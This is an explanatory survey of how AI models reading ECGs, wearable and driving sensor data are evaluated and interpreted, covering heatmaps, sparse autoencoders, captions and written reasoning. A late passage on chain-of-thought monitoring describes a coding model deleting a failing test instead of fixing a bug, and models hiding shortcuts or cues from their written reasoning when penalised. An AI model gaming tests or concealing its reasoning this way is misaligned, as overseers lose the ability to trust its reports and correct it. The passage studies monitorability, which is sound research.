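Researchers could also judge the model by patient outcomes, such as improvement after anti-seizure drugs. That would depend less on the experts, but patients can improve for other reasons, and the recordings in this study were anonymous, so the researchers had no follow-up data. Without such evidence, "correct" means "what most of these experts would say". A model that learns from their labels may reproduce their threshold, including any bias they share. Its answers will be more consistent than theirs, but Alsherbini and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't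 help if the model consistently reports too many or too few cases.

Experts also disagree about X-rays and about what a law means, so their disagreement about signals doesn't prove that signals are harder to interpret than other material. But people who disagree about a law can quote the disputed words, which makes the argument easier for outsiders to follow.

### Age, sex and weak pumping from an ECG

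ECG models can avoid much of this problem when their labels come from somewhere other than the ECG, such as a date of birth or an ultrasound scan. This has let researchers find information in ECGs that doctors do not normally look for.

*Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used ECGs from 124,415 people at a Korean hospital. Its model identified a person's sex correctly 87% of the time and estimated age with an average error of 8.4 years, compared with roughly 14 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The model did no better than chance at predicting blood type, which suggests that the method does not find patterns in everything.

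Much of the information about a person's sex seems to lie in how the leads relate to each other. When the model scored one man and one woman, it ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time with all twelve leads, but only 81% with one.

*Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* (Berger, Preuer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, trained on 435,203 recordings from four continents. The model's estimates correlated with real age at 0.90 in a separate group of 14,462 Austrians, but its average error was still around eight or nine years on most of the public datasets.

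Part of that error may be information about health. Berger and colleagues found that people whose ECG looked at least eight years older than they were had about twice the risk of death. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* (Wilsgaard, Rosamond and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,108 Norwegians for about six years. Each additional 6.2 years of apparent age was associated with a 24% higher risk of a heart attack or stroke, after adjusting for blood pressure, smoking and other known risks. Including apparent age improved prediction modestly, so a model that always gave a person's exact age would be less useful to a doctor.

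Weak pumping matters more for treatment. Doctors use an ultrasound scan to measure the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognize patients whose share was below 35%, in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*. Given one patient below that threshold and one who wasn't, the network ranked them correctly 94% of the time. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a more recent review, gives a range of 88% to 93% for models of this kind.

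These figures can overstate how well the models would work in practice. At a balanced setting, the network of Hughes and colleagues flagged 86% of patients with weak hearts and cleared 86% of those without, but only 40% of the patients it flagged had a weak heart, because the condition was uncommon. When they tried it on mostly healthy British volunteers, its ranking score fell from 94% to 74%. In trials, such systems have found more disease early but have not reduced deaths, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

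Models still do better than experts in direct comparisons. In one test, EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease, was right 77% of the time and cardiologists 64%, according to Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. Cardiologists who could see EchoNext's risk score improved to 69%, as Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. The comparison was not entirely fair to the cardiologists, who could not examine the patients or see their medical histories. The labels used as ground truth may also be biased, because they came from clinicians' interpretations, as AJMC (2025) notes.

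### Invisible or overlooked

One explanation for these results is that people cannot see the information. GE HealthCare, which sells ECG machines, describes some direct evidence for this from a study of a model that predicted which patients would die. Three cardiologists looked at ECGs that doctors had read as normal, from patients who later died. They could not see the patterns the model had used, even after the researchers showed them labelled examples from patients who had died or survived.

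The other explanation is that nobody had looked. Doctors have little reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from an ECG when the patient's sex is already in the notes. They had more reason to look for signs that the heart was pumping weakly, but they needed large collections of ECGs matched with ultrasound scans to discover which features indicated this.

Hughes and colleagues provide good evidence for this second explanation. They took five measurements that a doctor can make from an ECG by hand, including the heart rate and the height of one wave in one lead, and gave them to a simple model with only six adjustable numbers. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the neural network, which has 159,153 adjustable numbers. The best single measurement achieved 77%.

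A larger model that used 555 standard measurements reached 92%, which was not significantly different from the network's result. Most of what the network found was therefore present in measurements that software already made. A person could look up any one of these measurements, but nobody could combine all 555 by eye to see the overall pattern.

Cardiologists can learn some of what an AI model detects in ECGs. In *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model*, Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues extracted six ECG findings from a model that detects weak pumping and explained them in a video. Seven cardiologists read ECGs before and after watching it, and their average accuracy rose from 63% to 74%. They identified 71% of the patients with weak pumping, up from 37%, but correctly cleared only 77% of the other patients, down from 88%. Part of the change came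 from calling more ECGs abnormal, but the gain was much larger than the loss, so they had probably also become better at telling the two groups apart.

The teaching may partly explain why the mortality study had a different result. Its cardiologists saw examples and had to work out the pattern themselves, while Katsushika and colleagues told theirs which waves to examine and what to look for. So the mortality study does not prove that its patterns were impossible to learn. But even after the video, the seven cardiologists misread about a quarter of the ECGs.

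The model probably detects weak pumping from an ECG better than doctors do because doctors had overlooked several useful signs and because it combines more of them than a person can. A cardiologist who doubts the model's warning would therefore do better to order an ultrasound scan than to rely on their own reading of the ECG.

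## What explanations of a sensor model's decisions reveal

A cardiologist who doubts a model's warning might find it easier to judge if software showed which parts of the ECG led to it. Most such software produces a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. However, heatmaps of ECG models are often unreliable. In a controlled experiment with simulated signals, fewer than half of the participants could reliably predict a classifier's decisions even when the heatmaps were perfectly accurate.

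### Computing a heatmap

The simplest method is occlusion. The software replaces a short stretch of the signal with a flat line, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If the estimated probability of disease falls from 90% to 60%, that stretch scores 30 points. The software then repeats the test for every other stretch of the signal.

Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each reading. One of the best known, integrated gradients, compares the recording with a baseline, an input that should contain no information, such as a flat line. It gives reading i this score:

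IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dt, with the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ measured at the point b + t(x − b)

Here f is the model's output, x is the recording and b is the baseline. As t goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the recording. At each step, the software calculates how steeply the output would change if only reading i changed slightly. The integral is the average of these slopes, which the software multiplies by the difference between reading i and its baseline value.

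Suppose a toy model takes three readings and outputs x₁ × x₂ + x₃. The output is 7 for the readings 2, 3 and 1, and 0 for a baseline of three zeros. The slope for the first reading equals the second reading, which rises from 0 to 3 as the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual readings. That slope averages 1.5, so the first reading scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second reading also scores 3, and the third scores 1. The scores add up to 7, the difference between the two outputs. Researchers call this property completeness.

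The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. A reading that equals its baseline always scores zero, because the first part of the formula is then zero. If a heart stops for three seconds and the ECG goes flat, a heatmap with a flat baseline leaves the pause uncoloured, even if the pause is why the model raised the alarm. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stretch of ECG has no natural "off" state, and that the choice of replacement often dominates the explanation.

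### Patterns without a location

A heatmap over time works best when the evidence is in one place, such as a single abnormal heartbeat. But a model might detect a tremor from a 5 Hz rhythm in wrist movement. A ten-second recording contains 50 cycles of that rhythm, all providing the same evidence. Occlusion gives every cycle the same low score, because 49 others remain when one is hidden. Integrated gradients produces a map that is flat except for a small ripple repeated in every cycle. A viewer would see that the model had used the whole recording but not that it had responded to a rhythm.

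In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it made its decisions. It separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes frequencies above it. The heatmap over time showed only a repeating pattern, from which nobody could have worked out that the network was filtering by frequency.

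Their remedy is to score the recording's components, such as the frequencies it contains, instead of moments in time. The software first splits the recording into these components with a reversible transform. It then changes them gradually from their baseline values to their real ones. At each step it converts them back into an ordinary signal and gives that to the unchanged model. The formula needs a small adjustment, because Fourier components are complex numbers, but the scores still add up to the change in output. For the hand-built network, the new map highlights only 1 Hz for the slower wave and only 4 Hz for the faster one.

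The same approach works with other components. For an EEG seizure detector, Kechris and colleagues scored statistically independent sources, which the electrodes record mixed together. For a time series foundation model, they scored the trend and the seasonal cycle separately. But someone has to choose the components, and a poor choice can hide what the model responds to. A brief spike contains a wide range of frequencies, so a frequency map would spread it across many of them, much as a time map spreads a rhythm across many moments. An investigator who doesn't know in advance what a model responds to may have to try several kinds of map.

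Heatmaps over time are also poor at showing the spacing between events. *Benchmarking neural networks for detection of arrhythmias with 12-lead ECGs* found that heatmaps highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, but often failed to show the importance of heart rate or the PR interval. The PR interval is the delay between the start of activity in the heart's upper chambers and the spike.

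Menadjiev and colleagues try to make explanations more meaningful by scoring whole waves of a heartbeat instead of single readings. Their software describes each wave by features such as its height and width, and scores the patient's age and sex on the same scale. To test a wave's importance, it replaces the wave with a plausible alternative instead of a flat line. The method works well when cardiologists have already marked the waves, but its faithfulness score on ECGs fell from 0.83 to 0.50 when the software had to find the regions itself. Engineers who monitor a gearbox may have no agreed regions to start from.

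### Testing heatmaps against the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. A heatmap can look sensible to a doctor but be unfaithful, for example if it highlights the part of the heartbeat that a textbook would mention when the model relied on something else.

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 heatmap methods on ECG models. They trained ten models for each of nine diagnoses on more than 870,000 ECGs, each reduced to one averaged heartbeat. The ten models for each diagnosis differed only in their random starting values, and all were accurate. The 90 models and 12 methods produced over 1.5 million heatmaps.

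When Arends and colleagues applied different explanation methods to the same model and the same ECG, closely related methods sometimes gave nearly identical maps, with correlations of up to 0.96. Methods from different families hardly agreed. The methods measure different quantities, so this disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong. But a doctor who sees only one map cannot know that another method would have highlighted a different part of the heartbeat.

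The maps also varied between models that did the same job. Across the ten models for a diagnosis, maps from the same method had an average correlation of only 0.52. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models, since two accurate models can rely on different features. Even so, a researcher should not treat one model's heatmap as a discovery about the disease.

To check whether the maps depended on what a model had learned, Arends and colleagues gradually replaced the weights of one model with random numbers. A faithful map should lose all resemblance to the original, and most did. Maps from three methods, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, still somewhat resembled the originals after the whole model had become random. Earlier studies found the same fault in heatmaps of images, so it is not specific to signals.

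Arends and colleagues also altered the data points that each method had ranked as most important, up to 30% of the input. Before the changes, the models ranked a patient with the diagnosis above one without it more than 95% of the time. Altering the points that SmoothGrad had ranked highest reduced this rate to about 50%, no better than guessing. For most methods, the rate fell to about 75%. For GradCAM it fell only to 92%, so the parts that GradCAM had highlighted had little effect on the models' rankings.

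SmoothGrad therefore did best when the researchers altered the data, and it was the most consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.82. But it was also one of the three methods whose maps stayed partly the same when the weights were randomized, so a hospital that wanted one trustworthy method could not choose SmoothGrad just because it did best on the other two tests.

Other studies have ranked the methods differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram (2022)* compared eleven methods and found GradCAM the best by a large margin. Two of its three measures give a map a higher score for highlighting the place where the evidence is supposed to be, even if the model used something else. This may explain part of the disagreement.

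Heatmaps can also pass strict tests. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the 20% of features that the heatmaps scored highest reduced the model's confidence by 42.6%, while removing random features reduced it by only 12.4%. Replacing the model's weights with random ones also changed the heatmaps substantially. A heatmap can evidently be informative about a particular model, but someone has to check this for each model.

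The results of the checks depend on how the tester removes data. Menadjiev and colleagues' method scored 0.83 on ECGs when they replaced waves with realistic ones, but 0.37 when the replacement did not resemble real data.

In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the main conclusion of Arends and colleagues but note that all the data came from one hospital and all the models had the same design. Newer designs might produce more stable maps. They also point out that nobody measured whether the maps changed doctors' decisions, and propose randomized trials in which some doctors see only the model's answer and others also see an explanation. In an earlier study they cite, clinicians gave such maps an average usefulness rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

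One reason for the low rating may be that even a faithful map is vague. Arends and colleagues give the example of a highlighted T wave, the part of the ECG that shows the heart recovering after each beat. The model might have responded to the wave's height, shape or end time, and the highlighting would look the same in all three cases.

### Testing whether people understand heatmaps

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding by forward simulation, in which people try to predict a model's decision from its explanation. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and about a third with a technical background.

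Each participant saw wavy lines with a heatmap on top and had to predict whether an AI would label each line "Class A" or "Class B". There was no real AI. Baer and colleagues made each line from 200 random steps and added a bump 30 points long, upwards for Class A and downwards for Class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the bump was hard to find without help. The heatmap showed where the bump was, but not whether it pointed up or down. A participant who understood the rule would check whether the highlighted stretch contained a peak or a valley.

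Participants practised on 20 lines, with the AI's answer shown after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Some saw heatmaps that covered the bump exactly. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted area sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the bump. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap of heatmap and bump | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
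|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The data don't show whether accuracy changed between 100% and 85%. They are compatible with anything from a drop of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about two. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, probably because most people were already close to guessing. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 75% of the predictions right.

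The 51 people shown perfect heatmaps averaged 69%, but their scores varied widely. 23 of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. Some of the lines were ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, so a perfect score may not have been possible, but this can't explain why so many people learned almost nothing. They may have struggled partly because they did not know how to use a heatmap. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

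People who predicted well did not always give a good explanation either. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 named peaks and valleys as the pattern. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named nothing. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or recognised the right shape but been unable to describe it.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although both groups were predicting at close to chance. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and then only fairly weakly. So if a company's survey shows that customers find its explanations clear, that is weak evidence that they understand the product.

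The experiment cannot show how well experts would do with real signals. Its participants typically spent about 12 minutes on an abstract task with unlabelled axes. A cardiologist would know the names of the waves and might notice a highlight in an odd place, but might also trust a wrong heatmap because it matched a textbook. Real heatmap methods can make scattered or systematic errors as well as sideways shifts. Nobody knows how much overlap they achieve, so these results cannot be combined with those of Arends and colleagues to predict how well people would understand a real ECG model. Since every participant saw a heatmap, the study also does not show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than no heatmap.

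The simulated AI was also always right. Real models sometimes learn the wrong pattern, such as interference from a particular machine, and a faithful heatmap would highlight that interference. Whether people would notice is probably the most important question for safety, and Baer and colleagues leave it for future research.

Most participants would probably have done much better if someone had told them to check whether the coloured part was a peak or a valley. Cardiologists who watched a video about what to look for also became better at detecting weak hearts from an ECG. But the developers of a real model often cannot give such advice, because they do not know what rule the model uses and may have to look inside it to find out.

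### Splitting a model's activity into features

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of input. A network can store more features than it has activations by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single activation usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to separate the overlapping features.

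Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, applied sparse autoencoders to Chronos-T5-Large, a time series foundation model with 710 million parameters. Each layer of Chronos produces 1,024 activations, which the autoencoder processes in two steps:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂z + b₁

In the first step, it multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W₁ to produce 8,192 feature values, then keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. In the second, it uses only those 64 values to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ until the rebuilt activations x̂ are close to the original. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialize, ideally in something a person would recognize.

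The autoencoder's features come without names. For a language model, a researcher can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If they are all about bridges, the name is obvious. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders (2026)*, a language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from such passages, then used it to predict how active the feature would be on new ones. If the predictions fail, the explanation is probably wrong.

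The strongest examples of a feature in a forecasting model are stretches of wavy line. They might share a slope, a rhythm, a recent jump or a shape that has no name. A viewer could easily see a similarity that has nothing to do with the feature, much as several participants in Baer and colleagues' study decided that the AI was using the trend.

### What the features of Chronos do

Mishra labelled features without a human viewer by creating artificial signals with known properties, such as an upward trend, a sudden jump or a seasonal cycle. A feature received one of ten labels if its activity correlated strongly enough with the matching property. Only 17.2% of the 49,152 features at the six points Mishra examined in Chronos received a label.

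Mishra then tested whether features mattered by removing them one at a time. Each test set one feature to zero, rebuilt the activations and let Chronos finish its forecast. The forecast became less accurate in all 392 tests. The table shows the results for the three layers Mishra tested, with 64 features removed from each. The error is a standard score for forecasts that give probabilities, and lower is better.

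| Layer | Features with a label | Features in use | Average rise in error | Largest rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.05 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 23.3% | 5.15 | 38.61 |
| Final | 59.8% | 54.0% | 3.73 | 11.65 |

Removing features from the middle layer did the most damage, yet about three quarters of that layer's features had no label. The final layer was much better labelled but less important, so an investigator who looked only where labels were plentiful would miss the layer that mattered most. The middle layer's labels do give some idea of its role, since the most common was an upward jump and seasonal cycles were rare.

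The low share of labelled features may make Chronos look harder to understand than it is. In all three layers, the share of features with a label was close to the share in use, so many of the unlabelled features may have been inactive. There were also only ten labels, so some of the other unlabelled features may respond to patterns that a person could easily recognise but that Mishra's artificial signals did not include.

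The removal tests are also less impressive than they sound. The remaining 200 of the 392 tests were on the final layer, and they all raised the error by nearly the same amount, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Most of that damage probably came from replacing the original activations with an imperfect copy, which happened in every test, since 200 different features are unlikely to be equally important. When Mishra removed all 200 features together, the error hardly changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58.

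The evidence is better in the middle layer, where the effects of single features varied widely and removing 64 features together increased the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Some features clearly matter to the forecast, but the tests do not show that all of them do.

### Better labels and doubts about the method

Labelling is easier when experts have already named the patterns. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an ECG foundation model and compared its features with diagnoses and measurements from the same recordings. For 16 diagnoses, the best single feature ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 88% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the best single activation in the original model. Part of this gain may come from choosing the best of 8,192 features rather than 768 activations.

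A language model then described each feature based on the stretches of ECG that activated it most, and used only that description to predict the feature's activity on other recordings. Duan and colleagues had already excluded features that were rarely active, weak or spread over many leads, so the descriptions do not cover everything the ECG model uses. But removing features linked to a diagnosis selectively changed the ECG model's outputs, which suggests that at least some of the labels correspond to something it relies on.

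The labels may not hold up when the autoencoder is retrained, however. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) compared six ECG models by training 450 sparse autoencoders, including three for each setting that differed only in their random starting values. On a large set of hospital ECGs, the similarity between the features from different runs was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical features. The model used in *CADENCE* had the lowest similarity of the six. Two teams studying the same model could therefore produce quite different lists of features. The features were more consistent as a group, since the spaces they covered in different runs overlapped by 70% to 78%.

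Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee useful features. The autoencoders reconstructed activations most accurately for the model HuBERT-ECG, but individual features matched clinical measurements best in another model, ECG-JEPA. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for forecasting models. Its autoencoder discourages features from switching on and off when neighbouring stretches of signal look alike. It reproduced the model's forecasts more accurately than four alternatives, but it wasn't consistently better at matching physical properties such as slope and volatility. The paper recommends six separate checks, including whether a feature follows a measurable property of the signal and whether removing the feature changes the forecast.

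Another approach is to design features that are easier to describe. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict outcomes such as death from 48 hours of intensive care records. Each feature has a time window and a short list of variables. A language model wrote the feature labels, and four clinicians generally found them plausible. But the variables in a hospital record already have names, unlike the shapes in a raw waveform. Plausible labels also may not be faithful to the features they describe.

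These methods need access to the model's activations, which a company may not share. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the signals themselves and uses the model's outputs to find which features affect its decisions. An outsider could use the method on a closed system, but it explains how the system responds to changes in the signal, not what happens inside.

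*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) questions whether forecasting models always need such analysis. Yıldırım trained small, single-layer versions of PatchTST, a well-known forecasting model, which did about as well as deeper versions on eight standard datasets. If these models had packed many overlapping features into a few activations, larger autoencoders should have uncovered more of those features and preserved the forecasts better. But autoencoders with eight times as many features changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average. Making the most active features five times stronger also had little effect on the forecasts.

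This is good evidence that small models can forecast these datasets without superposition, but only weak evidence about Chronos, which is much larger and has to handle many kinds of data. Yıldırım also cites a more general problem with sparse autoencoders, which can find apparently meaningful features even in untrained transformers. A feature's label may therefore describe the data rather than anything the model has learned. Tests that remove or strengthen features are a better guide, if they separate the effect of the feature from the effect of using the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the model's activations.

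Yıldırım's results also support the simpler option of using a linear model, which forecasts about as well as a transformer on many standard datasets and doesn't need an autoencoder. However, foundation models have lower errors on the broader GIFT-Eval test, which suggests that a linear model would sometimes be less accurate.

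## Describing sensor data in words

A heatmap marks parts of a signal but leaves the reader to work out what they mean. Describing the signal in words is more direct, and software can now do this for millions of days of wearable data. However, very different signals can have the same description. Some driving models also output reasons for their actions, but in tests those reasons often had little effect on the path the model planned.

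### Captions from templates

Early projects put sensor readings into words and gave them to a chatbot. *Safety Fears Raised Over Risks of 'Penetrative AI'*, in Communications of the ACM, describes researchers who, in 2024, turned a phone's readings into phrases such as "step count: 10/min" and asked ChatGPT what the user was doing. The researchers reported encouraging results, but one critic knew of no analysis of how often ChatGPT's answers made no sense.

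Zhang and colleagues trained SensorLM, a wearable-data model, on pairs of sensor data and text, much as image models are trained on photographs with captions. They had 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people with Fitbit or Pixel Watch devices, but no human descriptions of it, so they wrote software that produces captions at three levels.

| Level | What the software reports | Example |
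|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) | Heart rate averaged 88.7, ranging from 70.8 to 134.9 |
| Structural | Trends, spikes and drops | Heart rate fell between minutes 680 and 960 |
| Semantic | Activities, sleep and moods | The user cycled outdoors from minute 1,121 to minute 1,133 |

At each level, the software puts its results into one of 15 or 20 sentence templates, so that the model does not learn only one wording. The semantic captions are the easiest to understand, but the software copies them from the device's record or the wearer's log. If the device mistook a bumpy bus ride for cycling, the caption would repeat the mistake.

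SensorLM trained on two tasks at once. In the first, it had to match 1,024 days of data with their captions. It converted each day and each caption into a list of numbers, and training made the lists of matching pairs more alike and those of mismatched pairs less alike. In the second, it predicted each word of a caption from the sensor data and the words before it. The first task lets people search for a day by describing it, and the second lets the model write captions for new data.

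Zhang and colleagues then tested SensorLM on 20 activities without any further training. Given one day with an activity and one without it, SensorLM ranked the day with the activity higher 84% of the time on average. When it had to choose one of the 20 activities, it was right about 31% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Two general language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, did no better than chance on the same data, which the researchers had thinned out to fit the models' limits.

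SensorLM did best at matching data to captions. Given a day of data and about 40,000 captions, it picked the right caption 96% of the time. The task is probably easier than it sounds, because the captions include exact start and end times, and few days share the same ones. SensorLM was much worse at predicting health conditions. It ranked a person with high blood pressure above one without it only 60% of the time, and the figure for anxiety was 65%, about the same as for models trained without any text.

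The best type of caption depended on the question. For activities, training on structural and semantic captions together worked best, giving the 84% result, and adding statistical captions reduced it to 66%. But for high blood pressure, statistical captions alone worked slightly better than that combination, so a description that helps someone find a bicycle ride may omit information a doctor needs.

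### TimeCap's open rules

Zhang and colleagues have not released their data or caption software, so outsiders cannot check how the software identifies spikes. *TIMECAP* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026) presents an open alternative, TimeCap, which also uses templates rather than a language model, so the same data always produces the same captions. The team used it to write about 7 million captions for 19 kinds of iPhone and Apple Watch data from 2,081 people.

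TimeCap's rules are explicit. A spike in heart rate must reach at least 100 beats per minute and stand out from the surrounding values by at least 5. A trend must last at least ten readings and follow a straight line reasonably closely. Anyone who disagrees with a caption can find the rule behind it, change the threshold and regenerate the captions. TimeCap adds a fourth level that combines several channels, for example by giving the average heart rate, steps and distance for a walk.

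To test whether the captions were useful, Rosenblattl and colleagues trained one language model on health labels alone and another on the same labels plus captions. The model trained with captions did better in 29 of 32 comparisons, which covered eight yes-or-no questions, two model sizes and two measures of accuracy. But on the medical questions it ranked pairs of people correctly only 59% to 70% of the time, so the researchers warn against using it for decisions about individuals.

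Open rules can still produce wrong captions. Rosenblattl and colleagues acknowledge that TimeCap can describe a stretch of missing data as an event if the device filled the gap with zeros. A caption might then report a drop in activity when the wearer had only taken off the watch. An engineer could find this mistake by checking the data and the code, which a person with only the caption could not do.

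### One caption for two heartbeats

Suppose a sensor calculates heart rate from the time between successive beats, and produces these two series of 12 values:

| | Heart rate in beats per minute |
|---|---|
| First person | 62, 65, 70, 76, 81, 84, 82, 78, 73, 68, 64, 61 |
| Second person | 76, 62, 84, 65, 81, 61, 73, 82, 64, 78, 68, 70 |

A caption for the first series might read: "Heart rate averaged 72, with a minimum of 61, a maximum of 84 and a standard deviation of 8. There were no spikes or lasting trends." TimeCap works with averages over a minute or more, but its thresholds would give the same result here because no value reaches 100 and the series does not follow a straight line.

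The same caption is correct for the second series, which contains the same 12 values in a different order. But the two series differ medically. The first person's heart speeds up and slows down smoothly, as a healthy heart often does during one slow, deep breath. The second person's heart rate jumps around without a pattern, which is typical of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that can lead to a stroke. A doctor who saw the second series would probably order an ECG.

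Twelve different values can be arranged in 12! = 479,001,600 orders, all with the same mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation. In general, many signals fit the same caption, so a reader who has only the caption cannot tell which signal it describes.

The software could also report the average change from one beat to the next, which is about 4 in the first series and 14 in the second. That would tell these two people apart. But somebody has to know in advance that this measure matters, and the longer caption would still fit many other signals. A caption that left nothing out would be as long as the signal and just as hard to read.

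Captions of photographs leave out information too. "A dog on a sofa" omits the colour of the dog and the broken vase behind it. But a reader can check that caption by looking at the photograph, while most people would learn little by checking a heart-rate caption against the trace, because they lack the skill to read the trace and needed the caption for that reason.

### Who can check a description

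The wearer can check some captions from memory, such as one about a bicycle ride. A programmer can check that a TimeCap caption follows from its rule. Neither check shows whether the caption includes everything important. Judging that requires someone who can read the signal and knows what the caption is for.

Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of 200 captions with what their templates had produced, but did not report any human ratings of SensorLM's captions. On one common measure of similarity, SensorLM scored 0.92 out of 1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86. Gemini had been no better than chance at recognising activities, so a high score on this measure may require little more than imitating the style of the examples in its instructions. The gap was wider on a stricter measure of shared wording, where SensorLM scored 0.40 and Gemini scored 0.20.

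*OpenTSLM* (2025) presents a language model that accepts time series as well as text. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of the model's written explanations of ECGs, with at least two reviewing each. They judged 92.9% of the interpretations correct or partly correct. But only 65.5% of their ratings were positive for recognising patterns in the ECG and 62.5% for clinical reasoning, compared with 85.1% for using context such as the patient's age. The model therefore did worst on the parts that a lay reader would find hardest to check. Some cardiologists also gave consistently higher ratings than others.

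Expert time is expensive, so another option is to have a language model check the descriptions. *Cardiologent* (2026), which describes a system for assessing heart rhythms, used a language model to grade written reasoning. Its grades agreed with those of cardiologists as closely as the cardiologists agreed with each other. But the grader could compare each answer with a reference based on the known diagnosis. A hospital would have no such reference for a new patient, and two models that share a misconception could agree on a wrong description.

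### Written reasoning and oversight

Captions describe a model's input. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words before an answer or action. If a coding model plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, the plan may appear in its reasoning, and a person or a second model can stop it before it acts.

A pure sensor model, such as the Pixel Watch's heart-rate network or a robot's controller, has no such text. The intermediate steps in its calculations are all numbers.

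Even for language models, the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) cites experiments in which models often relied on a cue, such as an opinion stated by the user, without mentioning it in their reasoning. Training could make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might keep taking them without mentioning them. A supervisor who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened.

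### Driving models that give reasons

Developers can make a sensor-driven system write reasons for its actions by building a language model into it. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence or more about the scene, and then plans a movement. For example, it might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. Anyone can look at the camera image to check that the pedestrian is there, but not everyone could check a description of a heart trace against the trace. It is much harder to check whether the pedestrian was the reason the model slowed down.

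Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish between functional reasoning, which improves the action, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. Reasoning can be one without the other. For example, writing about the scene might help a model plan a better path even if it didn't choose that path for the reasons it wrote.

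In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of a driving model's written reasoning by editing it. After the model wrote its reasoning about a recorded scene, they changed the text and had the model plan its path again from the same images. In one kind of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In another, the researchers deleted the text.

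Any edit might disturb the model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. In a separate test without edits, they counted how often the path ended on the side the model had stated. The table shows the results for three models on the same driving scenes, with the effects of the edits as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

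| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | under 1% | 71 of 155 |

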